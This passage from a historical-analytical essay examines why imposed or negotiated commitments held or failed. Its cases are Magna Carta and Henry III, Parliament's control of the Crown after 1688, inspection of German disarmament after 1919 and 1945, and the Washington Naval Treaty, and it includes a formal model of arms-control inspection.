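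One failure and one success are also limited evidence. Between 1215 and 1225 the committee disappeared, the restitution claims lapsed, a new king took the throne, the papacy changed sides and the royal party won the war. Any of these changes might have helped the charter survive, and the three conditions cover only some of them.

### Other explanations

According to Leeson and Suarez, the most popular rival explanation is that England was used to being ruled by council. Richard I spent much of his reign abroad, and a child was on the throne after 1216, so nobles and clergy had long experience of running the country and were ready to defend their role. *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* counters that the 1215 charter failed anyway. That failure shows that habit wasn't enough by itself, but habit may still have contributed, since the nobles of 1225 had nearly nine more years' experience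 of such government than those of 1215.

John's death must have mattered, because the restitution clauses concerned his seizures and the rebels distrusted him personally. His son had taken nothing from anybody, so the change of king was a type shift that for once favoured the weaker parties. McKechnie (1914), in *Magna Carta*, warned against tracing great events to the vices of one man, and looked instead to the powerful monarchy that the Norman kings and Henry II had built. But he was explaining where the charter came from, and even if the revolt had deep causes, the settlement could still have needed a different king to survive.

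The Crown reissued the charter in 1216 and 1225 because it wanted something from the people the charter protected. In 1216 a foreign prince held the capital and the royal party was looking for defectors. In 1225 the government needed money. Leeson and Suarez reject a different explanation, that the charter held because Marshal, a nobleman, was governing for a boy. They argue that he would then have strengthened the clauses that favoured nobles, but he removed the ones that helped them most. Their argument doesn't account for the government's need for support and money. The charter could not be tested against a secure, adult king until after 1227, when Henry took full control.

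### Did Henry III obey it?

Henry III obeyed the charter only in part. In 1233 he took the manor of Upavon in Wiltshire from a baron, Gilbert Basset, without any judgment, which the charter forbade. After a rebellion, he had to reverse the seizure in 1234 and admit that he had acted by his own will. He confirmed the charter that year and again in 1253, when the bishops pronounced excommunication on anyone who broke it. The repeated requests for confirmation suggest that people probably doubted he was keeping it. Still, the Church now supported the charter, after threatening the king in 1215 for observing it.

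The best evidence of restraint concerns Clause 12, which was removed in 1216. Henry still asked assemblies of his subjects for general taxes, and after 1237 they gave him none for more than thirty years. He wanted the money badly but did not simply take it. The charter may have restrained him mainly by keeping him short of money. Vincent suggests that because it limited the Crown's traditional ways of extracting money, such as exploiting feudal rights over inheritances and marriages, kings who wanted to fight in France came to depend on taxes, which needed consent.

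Subjects could use this power over money for their own ends. Leeson and Suarez note that in 1290 baronial interests asked Edward I to expel the Jews in return for consenting to a tax. They treat this, with some discomfort, as a sign that Magna Carta was working.

Vincent is more doubtful about the charter's effect on how kings behaved. He sees no sign that late medieval England was better ruled than its neighbours, and the English became notorious for deposing their kings, starting with Edward II in 1327. Clause 61 had at least protected the king's person, but without its committee, subjects who could not control a king had only the older and much more dangerous remedy of removing him.

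### The second trial, 1258–1267

A group of barons tried supervision again in 1258. UK Parliament's *The Provisions of Oxford* describes a council of fifteen that would govern alongside Henry. He and the reformers each nominated twelve of the twenty-four men who would choose the council, so the scheme was less one-sided than the one in 1215. The council would choose the king's chief ministers, who would answer to it and to a parliament meeting three times a year. The 1215 committee could act only after a violation, by seizing property, whereas the new council was meant to make violations harder to commit by running the government.

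It lasted longer than the twenty-five had, but the reformers also began investigating local officials, which threatened some of their own members. UK Parliament's *Responses to the Provisions of Oxford* describes how Richard de Clare, earl of Gloucester, lost enthusiasm as local reform began to hurt his large interests. Simon de Montfort, earl of Leicester, insisted that they keep the oath they had all sworn. Henry exploited the split. By 1261 he had regained power, and the pope had released him from his oath and condemned the Provisions. Montfort left for France.

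Discontented barons called Montfort back in 1263, and that July they forced Henry to accept conciliar control again. By November he had retaken his administration (Brand 2009, *The Revised Provisions in Action, 1263–7*). The two sides then put their dispute to Louis IX of France, who had a high reputation for justice. In January 1264 he ruled against the Provisions completely. UK Parliament suggests he may have realised what they could mean for other monarchs. An arbiter with enough standing for a king to accept was likely to be another king, and therefore likely to oppose conciliar control as Henry did.

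Montfort rejected the ruling, went to war and captured Henry at Lewes in May. The council of fifteen still could not function, because most of the major barons had by then gone over to Henry. Montfort replaced it with a council of nine, mainly his friends and dependants. Montfort, who was enforcing the agreement, had become the dominant party. He died in battle against the king's son the following year.

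Louis's ruling had expressly preserved the charters and liberties that England had before 1258, including Magna Carta. In 1267, with Henry firmly back in power, his government issued the Statute of Marlborough, which adopted much of the reformers' legislation on courts, land and the seizure of goods, and required everyone, including the king, to observe Magna Carta. Parts of the statute are still in force. It did not provide for a council, and Parliament did not gain lasting control of the Crown until the settlement of 1688–89.

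## How did Parliament bind the English Crown after 1688?

English kings were already bargaining with their subjects for taxes in 1225, when Henry III granted a charter in return for a tax. The Stuarts, who came to the English throne in 1603, tried to avoid this bargaining by selling Crown lands, titles and monopolies, and by forcing wealthy subjects to lend to them. North and Weingast describe a one-year loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617 at 10 percent interest. After a year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. Because forced loans were legally loans, not taxes, the king did not need Parliament's consent. Judges offered little protection, since he could dismiss them. James and his son Charles I each removed a chief justice who had ruled against the Crown.

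Charles I's quarrel with Parliament led to civil war and, in 1649, to his execution. The monarchy returned in 1660 under his son Charles II, who stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672. Charles's brother James II succeeded him and benefited from new town charters that kept his opponents, the Whigs, out of Parliament. Only one of the 104 members from the rechartered towns was a Whig. James then turned on his own supporters, and in 1688 they joined the Whigs to remove him. Parliament gave the crown to his daughter Mary and her husband William of Orange, the political leader of the Dutch Republic, and passed a series of laws that historians call the Revolution Settlement.

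### Taking away the power to act alone

North and Weingast argue that the settlement made the Crown's promises believable because the king could no longer change them alone. He needed Parliament's consent to raise a tax or change the terms of a loan, and potential lenders had representatives there. Parliament could audit his spending. Judges now kept their posts during good behaviour, so he could not dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. He also knew that his subjects had removed two kings in forty years.

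The king also benefited, because Parliament agreed to fund the government properly, which let William fight the war he wanted against Louis XIV of France. Magna Carta had given John almost no comparable benefit.

After 1688 the king's taxes ran out unless Parliament renewed them, whereas under the 1215 charter John kept whatever he had taken unless the twenty-five barons acted against him. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, describes how Parliament granted William the customs duties, over a fifth of his income, for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, quote James's warning that feeding him from time to time, to secure frequent Parliaments, would be "a very improper Method to take with him."

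Cox estimates the share of each monarch's income that Parliament could threaten. Early in their reign, William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox treats £0.7 million as permanent. Parliament could end the other £2.2 million, or 76 percent of the total, but only after a delay that Cox puts at a year. Because a later loss matters less than an immediate one, Cox discounts the 76 percent at a rate of 10 percent, which gives 0.76 ÷ 1.1, or about 69 percent. The same calculation for James II gives 7 percent.

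Parliament also forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. The ban couldn't physically stop an army, but Cox points out that a king who meant to crush Parliament would now have to break the law early in the attempt, which would give his opponents more time to organise.

North and Weingast argue that Parliament was kept from behaving as badly as the Stuarts had because only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and neither controlled the courts. They think this balance lasted for more than sixty years. Later in the eighteenth century Parliament became more powerful than the Crown, which the settlement's designers had not foreseen.

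### What the lenders did

A lender hands over money now in return for a promise, and loses it if he has misjudged the borrower. The amount he will lend and the interest he demands are therefore better evidence of trust than anything he might say about the king. North and Weingast also chose public borrowing because few other records from the period would let them test their argument. Their figures, in millions of pounds, include these:

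| Year | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1700 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |

In nine years the debt grew from 2 to 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. Prices rose by less than a quarter, so inflation explains little of this. On the eve of the revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at interest rates of 6 to 30 percent. It paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, 6 to 8 percent later in the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing would normally push interest rates up, so North and Weingast infer from the fall that lenders saw much less risk.

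Lenders care whether a government can repay as well as whether it will, and the new government had far more revenue. By Cox's account, tax receipts averaged about £1.5 million before the revolution and had tripled by 1700. Some of the new lending may therefore reflect this higher revenue rather than a king more likely to keep his promises. Cox would reply that Parliament voted the extra taxes because it could now control how the king spent them, which would make the higher revenue a result of the settlement.

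### Why did interest rates stay high?

Lenders still wanted 14 percent five years after the settlement, which is surprising if it had made the Crown trustworthy. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, finds that English rates took more than thirty years to fall to the level Holland paid. Several economic historians have concluded that 1688 changed little.

Pincus and Robinson call the interest rates a "red herring". A high rate gives a risky borrower more to gain by defaulting, so lenders who distrust a king tend to limit how much they lend him and for how long. If they come to trust him, the amount they lend should rise first. Cox largely agrees and adds that the Crown had no long-term debt of this kind before 1693, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 14 percent. Rates on short-term loans did fall, from about 10 percent in the early 1690s to between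 7 and 9 percent later in the decade.

This is a good defence of the theory, but the result it supports is weaker than the debt totals suggest. Cox puts long-term debt at only £1.2 million of the £8.4 million total in 1695. Most early lenders were apparently willing to trust the new government for a short time. Large-scale lending over decades came later, with long-term debt reaching £29.6 million in 1715.

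### Whose veto was it?

Stasavage sees a gap in the argument that Parliament protected lenders. Most of its members were landowners, who paid heavy taxes to service the debt and could have gained from a default, so their veto did not obviously make lenders safer.

One explanation is party politics. Financiers and their allies made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowning members wanted their votes on religion, the succession and war with France. In return, the landowners supported repaying government debt. A Whig majority even raised the tax on land between 1708 and 1710.

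In 1710 the Tories, who disliked both the debt and the land tax, took over the government and won a landslide. Although the constitution had not changed and England had been at war since 1702, shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. The next year it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company, without giving the creditors a choice. Interest rates dropped again after the Whigs returned in 1715, though peace must have helped.

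This is the best evidence that rules alone did not reassure lenders, but it may exaggerate their fear of default. Pincus and Robinson report that Whig financiers refused to lend to the Tory ministry, and some of them may simply have wanted it to fail.

Cox has a different objection to the idea of a veto over default. If the tax set aside for a loan brings in too little, the government defaults unless Crown and Parliament both agree to raise more. Neither can veto a default, because the other can cause one by refusing. Cox thinks the veto that mattered was over new borrowing. Without it, a king could have borrowed first and then left Parliament to choose between a new tax and a default.

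The Bank of England was founded in 1694 by subscribers to a government loan. It handled more and more of the government's money, and Stasavage argues that it could have cut off those funds if the government defaulted. To keep that protection, the lenders' allies needed only enough votes in one house of Parliament to block any law weakening the Bank, so inaction again worked against the strong party.

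### Were the rules new?

Pincus and Robinson accept that English politics changed sharply after 1688 but doubt that the settlement's rules were the cause, since most of them were old. A statute of Edward III had already called for a Parliament every year, whereas the declaration of 1689 asked only that Parliaments meet "frequently". Parliament had audited royal spending in the 1640s and again in the 1660s, and in 1641 it had abolished the Star Chamber, the court earlier kings had used to get their way. The threat of removal was not new either, since James II's father, Charles I, had been executed. Pincus and Robinson also think this threat was too blunt to hold William to the settlement. He vetoed bills and suspended a session of Parliament to stop others without provoking a rebellion.

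One explanation is that power had shifted toward Parliament. Trade had enriched merchants, manufacturers and townspeople, many of them Whigs, and William needed the Whigs because only they would pay for a full-scale war against France. Parliament could now enforce rules that earlier kings had evaded.

The case against the written rules is strong, but it weakens Cox's version less, because that version depends on how Parliament used them. Parliament had limited some taxes to a term of years before, though never on this scale. Pincus and Robinson themselves mention that William wanted the customs for life and got them for four years.

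### Punishing the minister

Even with control of money, Parliament had no easy way to punish William if he misused a grant. Deposing him risked another civil war. Refusing the next grant was safer, but with an English army in the field it might mean losing to France. William knew that Parliament didn't want that, so a threat to refuse him money was hard to believe.

Cox argues that Parliament bound the Crown by holding ministers responsible for what the king did. The king could act only on advice, and a minister had to answer for that advice even if the idea had been the king's own. If the Commons objected, they could refuse to grant the king money until he dismissed the minister.

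If the king wanted to spend the navy's money on something else, he needed a minister to carry out the order. A minister who obeyed could no longer plead that the king had commanded it, so he would expect to lose his office, and he had much less to gain from the diversion than the king did. He would probably refuse, and any replacement would face the same risk. Nobody had to act against the king directly, because he could do very little without officials. The poet John Dryden anticipated this in 1681, when he complained that a king bound always to follow counsel "can neither do wrong nor right, nor indeed anything".

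Parliament loses little by dismissing a minister, so its threat to do so is believable, and it seldom has to carry out the larger threat behind it, though that threat is still essential. Magna Carta had also banned some of King John's officers from office, but he kept several of them because he faced no immediate consequences for doing so.

The practice developed over years, and Cox admits that counting it as part of the settlement is unconventional. One landmark was 1697, when the Earl of Sunderland, who had managed Parliament from the royal court, had to resign. Courtiers could still advise the king privately afterwards, but nothing could be done until a minister took responsibility for it. Cox's later book, *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, describes a broader principle of removing officials' legal discretion over whether the state keeps its promises. The method depends on officials who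 have something to lose and whom the ruler cannot do without. It would do little to bind a ruler if only he could punish his officials.

### How far does money explain it?

King John needed the barons' goodwill in June 1215 but could hope to manage without it by the autumn, whereas William III needed Parliament every time a tax was about to expire. That recurring need is the most plausible reason the restraint lasted, and it held only because William could not raise enough money elsewhere. James II had been trying to build an overseas empire that would pay him directly, with little parliamentary oversight. Had he succeeded, the right to refuse taxes would have given Parliament much less power over the Crown.

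Needing money does not by itself restrain a ruler. Louis XIV fought the same wars as William but gave up little authority, because French kings had already secured control of their taxes. William's own choices, and not only Parliament, left him short of money. In 1689 he agreed to abolish a tax on hearths that had brought in £200,000 a year, and he chose to fight a very expensive war. Pincus and Robinson take this as evidence against the financial explanation, but a king who chooses an expensive war still depends on whoever can pay for it.

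Between 1688 and 1697 England gained a new king, entered a major war, founded a national bank, raised taxes sharply and began holding Parliament every year. The debt grew at the same time, so its growth can't show how much each change contributed. War was not the whole cause, because Parliament authorised no loans during Charles II's war with the Dutch in 1672–74, but in 1699–1700, with England at peace, it authorised loans worth 46 percent of the Crown's yearly income. The fright of 1710 shows that party mattered even when the rules stayed the same. No similar comparison separates the effects of short-term taxes from those of answerable ministers, because the two developed together and the power to dismiss ministers rested on the power to withhold money.

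## What became of the disarmament imposed on Germany after 1919?

The First World War victors' hold over Germany weakened with time, unlike Parliament's hold over William III. In 1919 Germany could not refuse the victors' terms, and their troops occupied the Rhineland, Germany's western borderland, which they had agreed to hand back in stages. Germany was weak then, but it had the population and industry to become dominant again. The Treaty of Versailles is therefore a test of whether a weak party will keep a promise made under pressure as it recovers.

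The Treaty of Versailles placed military limits on Germany with no end date. Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, by 31 March 1920. All had to be volunteers on long enlistments, so that Germany could not build a reserve by training large numbers of men for short terms. It also had to dissolve its General Staff. It could have no tanks, poison gas, submarines or military aircraft, and its navy could keep only six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Germany could not station troops or keep fortifications in the Rhineland or within fifty kilometres east of the Rhine.

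Marshal Foch, the French commander, had also wanted to control Germany's military budget. Tanner points out in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992) that the treaty included no such control and that Germany used the gap to invest heavily in weapons research.

Germany had no part in drafting the terms. Its delegation offered to accept the main ones if it could join the League of Nations at once and if other states also gave up conscription within two years. The Allies refused, but according to the summary in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, their reply called German disarmament one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments. The other states never followed, which gave German governments a lasting grievance.

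### How the inspections worked

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised the treaty's army clauses, and smaller commissions supervised the naval and air clauses. It had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks under a French general, Charles Nollet. The United States never ratified the treaty, so French officers took the American places. France therefore had four of the nine votes, Britain had two, and Italy, Belgium and Japan had one each. Belgium tended to agree with France, and together they had a majority.

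Inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, and made 33,381 inspections. The Germans had to destroy the weapons themselves while the inspectors watched. According to press figures from May 1922 that Tanner quotes, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

Nobody knew how many weapons Germany had left, because the inspectors never got a reliable initial count. The treaty took effect almost seven months after Germany signed it, and in the meantime the army had demobilised without supervision and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians.

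The Allied commission's inspectors also had no power to punish anyone. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, think the word "control" misleads English speakers, because the French *contrôle* means something closer to an audit. If inspectors were kept out of a factory, the commission could only appeal to higher Allied bodies, and any serious sanction needed the agreement of the heads of government. Some German liaison officers obstructed visits by not turning up, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. The commission got round this obstruction partly by paying informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever they revealed, with money the German government had to supply.

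### Known breaches and divided enforcers

In the first few years, the Allies knew about most of Germany's breaches. Germany missed its deadlines, its police looked like soldiers, and paramilitary groups kept their guns. In one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. The Allies disagreed about why this was happening. At San Remo in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that the German government was mostly unable to comply, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, argued that it was unwilling. The answer determined whether giving Germany more time would help it comply or only help it cheat.

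Further inspection could not settle this, because the inspectors also disagreed. In June 1920 the British general in charge of armaments reported that, apart from some guns made at Essen, he could not identify any definite violation. The section responsible for fortifications believed Germany was deliberately delaying. Foch's committee then drafted a protest accusing Germany of "bad faith", and Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had the words changed to "lack of goodwill".

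In May 1921 the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The threat worked, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms.

When French and Belgian troops carried out the threat to occupy the Ruhr in January 1923, they did so over unpaid reparations, not disarmament, and Britain refused to take part. The Germans responded with passive resistance and refused to deal with French or Belgian inspectors. The British agreed not to inspect without their allies, so inspections all but stopped for nearly two years. A sanction that only some of the Allies supported had left all of them largely unable to monitor German armaments. Also in 1923, the Allies replaced majority voting on the commission with unanimity, which gave the British officers a veto and slowed the commission's work further.

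When inspections resumed in 1924, the commission found that Germany was complying in 95 percent of cases. The exceptions included a revived General Staff under another name and short-term training for recruits. The Allies were due to leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925, but they stayed. The pressure worked because Germany wanted the territory back, and that October the arms maker Krupp finally began demolishing its gunmaking plant. But relations were improving, and in the Locarno agreements of 1925 Germany accepted its western borders. By the end of January 1926 the Allies had left the northern zone with several breaches unresolved, giving up one source of leverage.

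The largest breach the commission failed to detect took place outside Germany. Inspectors could visit any place in Germany, so the German army took its forbidden work to the Soviet Union. In March 1922 it signed a contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes there. By 1933, about 120 German fighter pilots had trained at an airfield at Lipetsk. Burns and Urquidi say the Allies did not know about the early arrangements, although Tanner thinks there were signs from the start. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published details from German Social Democrats, and the Soviets confirmed them. Days later, the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, which left on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations then had the right to investigate Germany by majority vote but never used it.

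Burns and Urquidi concluded from captured German documents that little else of importance had escaped the inspectors. They added, however, that people who violate treaties may not leave documents for historians to find.

### From concealment to open defiance

Rearmament didn't speed up much after the inspectors left, and foreign governments still learned a great deal from military attachés and the German press. In 1930 the head of the British army reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a section called "Generalstab", or general staff. Two years later the British attaché in Berlin described dummy anti-tank guns that were real except for the barrel and a few other parts, which were wooden. He reckoned that with hidden barrels the army could make them work within hours. Both men thought Germany was preparing for later expansion but was not yet dangerous. In 1931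 the German army had ten tanks in operation and 70 aircraft.

The Allies no longer had evidence they could use in public. France compiled a dossier on German violations in 1933 and asked Britain to check it. The War Office agreed with 90 percent of it, but the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, would not endorse it. He said that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as proof. He also hoped to save a disarmament conference in Geneva, which accusations might have wrecked. In January 1934 the Foreign Office decided to warn France that going to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently let the matter drop.

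Hitler had by then decided to triple the army to 300,000 men. This took about eighteen months because weapons and equipment were short. The treaty had evidently lengthened Germany's breakout time, which is how long a party that starts breaking a limit needs to gain an advantage the others can't reverse. It had done less to limit what Germans knew about building weapons. German firms and officers had spent the 1920s designing tanks at home and submarines in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland, so they could start production from tested designs.

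Hitler was also cautious about timing. The Saar, a valuable region that Germany had lost under the treaty, was due to return after a vote in January 1935, and the Germans feared that an open breach of the treaty might prompt France to occupy it first. Germany got it back on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that he had an air force, and a week later he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. These breaches were public, so no inspectors were needed to discover them. The League's Council condemned Germany in April. In June, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect cancelled the treaty's naval limits and legalised the submarines that Hitler had already authorised.

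In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, and France did not respond with force. Burns and Urquidi blame this partly on bad analysis of good information. The French had counted members of Nazi paramilitary groups as trained soldiers and did not realise how much stronger their own army was.

The power shift problem, that a threat which deters a weak party may not deter it once it is stronger, explains only part of this. In March 1935 Germany's standing army was still smaller than either the French or the British one. Punishment was still possible, but Germany had good reason to think it unlikely. In the terms of the repeated-dealing condition, the likelihood of punishment (q) fell well before the loss it would inflict (L). Many British officials no longer thought the terms were fair. The British attaché in Berlin wrote that petty restrictions engender petty evasions,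 and even the head of the British army called the treaty a "dictate". *The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023) traces the problem to earlier differences between Britain and France over the purpose of disarmament.

The inspections deserve a better reputation. In *German Disarmament After World War I*, Shuster (2006) considers them a success that reduced the threat Germany could pose, which seems right for the 1920s. The arrangement kept a great power without a serious air force or tank force for more than a decade, but it depended on governments that had less reason to enforce it each year.

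### The limits after 1945

After the Second World War the Allies occupied all of Germany, and its armed forces ceased to exist. The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 convinced Western governments that they needed German soldiers against the Soviet Union. In 1954 they agreed to let West Germany rearm within the Western European Union, a defence pact, and the country joined NATO the next year. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The Western European Union also restricted some conventional weapons and had its own Armaments Control Agency. Tanner describes this as control of rearmament, since it governed how an army would grow. This control ended in 1986.

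A second settlement came with reunification in September 1990, when the two German states signed a treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The German states reaffirmed that Germany would not make, possess or control nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. According to the text published by GHDI, an online archive of documents on German history, they also promised to cut the armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the army and air force. The cuts would begin when the first treaty limiting conventional forces across Europe took effect, so Germany would not be disarming alone, as it had in 1920.

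The troop ceiling has provided little evidence of restraint so far, because Germany has kept far fewer soldiers than the ceiling allowed. The nuclear promise is better evidence, since Germany has long had the industry and scientists to attempt a bomb.

Alliance membership probably mattered most. In 1929 France had over 350,000 soldiers in Europe and Poland over 250,000, while Germany was limited to 100,000 and had no allies obliged to help it. The Ruhr occupation had shown that this weakness was dangerous, and Tanner argues that German leaders saw illegal rearmament as the only answer. West Germany's NATO allies had promised to defend it, so it could accept limits with much less risk.

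Foreign troops also played different roles after the two world wars. Germany wanted the troops occupying the Rhineland to leave, and the last of them did in 1930. American and British troops in West Germany after 1955 also protected it from the Soviet Union, so its government had reason to want them to stay, which gave the two countries leverage with no fixed end date.

West Germany gained an army, allies and most of its sovereignty by accepting the limits, and the united country gained the rest of its sovereignty in 1990. Like Henry III in 1225, it received benefits in return for keeping its word, whereas in 1919 Germany had received little beyond an end to the war.

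The effect of domestic support is harder to isolate. Many Germans in the 1920s favoured disarmament on moral or political grounds, and Social Democrats exposed the work in the Soviet Union. But the army hid much from civilian ministers, and the ministers who knew often helped. Foreign officers also had the right to enter any barracks, which made the limits humiliating even for people who had no wish to fight again. Adenauer's promise came from an elected government that had negotiated for something in exchange.

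### Was total defeat enough?

A sceptic could say that none of this mattered much, and that West Germany would have obeyed almost any treaty the Allies wrote in 1954. In 1918 the German army marched home in good order, and its command structure and the factories of the Ruhr were intact. In 1945 there was no army left to hide anything, and foreign powers ran the country. Those powers kept some legal rights over Germany until 1990, so West Germany was never a fully independent state while it was subject to the limits on its military.

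Defeat surely explains a lot, especially how the limits began. But other states that lost the war and came under foreign control behaved differently. The peace treaties of 1947 also limited the forces of Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and all three blatantly broke these limits because Moscow, which controlled them, was preparing for war with Yugoslavia. Italy accepted limits the same year, and the Western powers relaxed them once they wanted Italy to rearm. Japan was occupied as thoroughly as Germany, but its peace treaty set no arms limits, and it restrained itself through its constitution.

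Defeat gave the victors influence over these countries, and how they used it depended on whom they feared next. West Germany's limits lasted partly because its allies wanted both to have its help and to restrain it, and because West Germany valued their protection more than the weapons it had given up. Since 1990, Germany has kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons without any occupying power to enforce it, which is the best evidence against the sceptic. But Germany has also had American protection throughout that time, so the evidence doesn't show what it would do without an ally.

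## Why did negotiated arms limits between great powers end?

The victors of the First World War imposed arms limits on Germany in 1919, when it could not refuse them. Great powers have also negotiated limits with rivals they could not defeat, when neither side had a court or an occupying army to make the other comply. There have been few such agreements, and most of the important ones have ended.

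### Inspectors and spies

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to compete in arms, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can let its rival's inspectors in. But an inspector who searches an air base for banned missiles also learns how well the base is defended.

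In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Arming costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If an attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ (tau). Detection ends the deal and leads to war or an arms race. Let S be what the two states together save by avoiding that outcome, and N the arming state's gain from having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished. With δ again the weight on the next period, a deal can deter secret cheating if

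δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλN − k

The left side is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because the watcher detects the work on them. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

As an invented example, suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.05, S = 2 and N = 4. If arming has a 30 percent chance of success per period, the watcher must be able to detect at least 39 percent of attempts, and this rises to 94 percent if the chance of success is 50 percent. If spies and satellites can detect that many, the rivals don't need inspectors.

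Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, and the model's second condition limits how much it can safely let them see. Suppose war is worth 5 to the watcher before any inspections, and 3 to the arming state, or 7 once it has the new weapons. If what inspectors learn raises the watcher's value above about 5.9 in the slower case, or about 5.1 in the faster one, no division of the benefits would keep both sides in the deal. Fast arming therefore requires more inspection, but the watcher can learn less from it before the deal fails. If inspectors learned nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

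Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that hid weapons work and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about inspections is persuasive, but their claim about the war depends on assuming that proof of disarmament would have satisfied a government that was also trying to remove Saddam.

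Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how small its military stockpiles were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection. Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded by 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count silos from space.

This theory explains why states sign so few agreements better than it explains why the signed ones end. Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan.

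### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The Spectator (1921) put the total at 66 ships. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the American share included thirteen under construction and two already afloat. Hughes could make this offer because the United States could outbuild everyone else. President Harding planned to talk sweetly first and, if that failed, to say "God damn you, it's a race!", according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

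The treaty in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. For the time being the Americans kept 18 ships, the British 22 and the Japanese 10. The three navies had to disable the rest within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

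There were no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be. Spies and newspapers could catch false or missing reports, since a battleship took years to build in plain view.

Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, so an American fleet would have to fight far from its supplies. Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the treaty restrained the United States, the country most able to build more ships.

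The navies scrapped their ships as promised and began competing in other types. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit their number, so the powers built cruisers up to those limits. It did cap total tonnage for aircraft carriers, but at levels far above what anyone had. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, describe how the United States and Japan turned unfinished capital ships into carriers, which later became more important than battleships. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 did limit cruisers, allowing Japan almost 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

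The treaty probably accounts for only part of the savings of the 1920s. Governments wanted to spend less anyway, and Congress paid for only two of the eight large cruisers it had authorised. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, thought economics was the real limit on navies. By the mid-1930s governments had found that building warships created jobs, so one of the main reasons for restraint had gone.

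Control of the Japanese navy had also passed to opponents of the limits. Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, and his rival Katō Kanji, who had declared in 1922 that war with America had begun that day, built up a faction against them. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) finds that the opposition was strongest among officers of the Naval General Staff. Prime Minister Hamaguchi got the London treaty ratified with the emperor's help, and was shot six weeks later. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy, and that the puzzle is why the government agreed. The Naval Institute's history suggests that the government was afraid, since the country had only just avoided a military coup.

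Japan followed the treaty's terms when it withdrew. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. Ambassador Saito's note rejected the ratio system and mentioned that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). In a telegram from London, Davis advised against "tying a can on Japan" for using a legal right (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Hull expressed regret, agreed that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and pointed out that two years remained for talks (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934).

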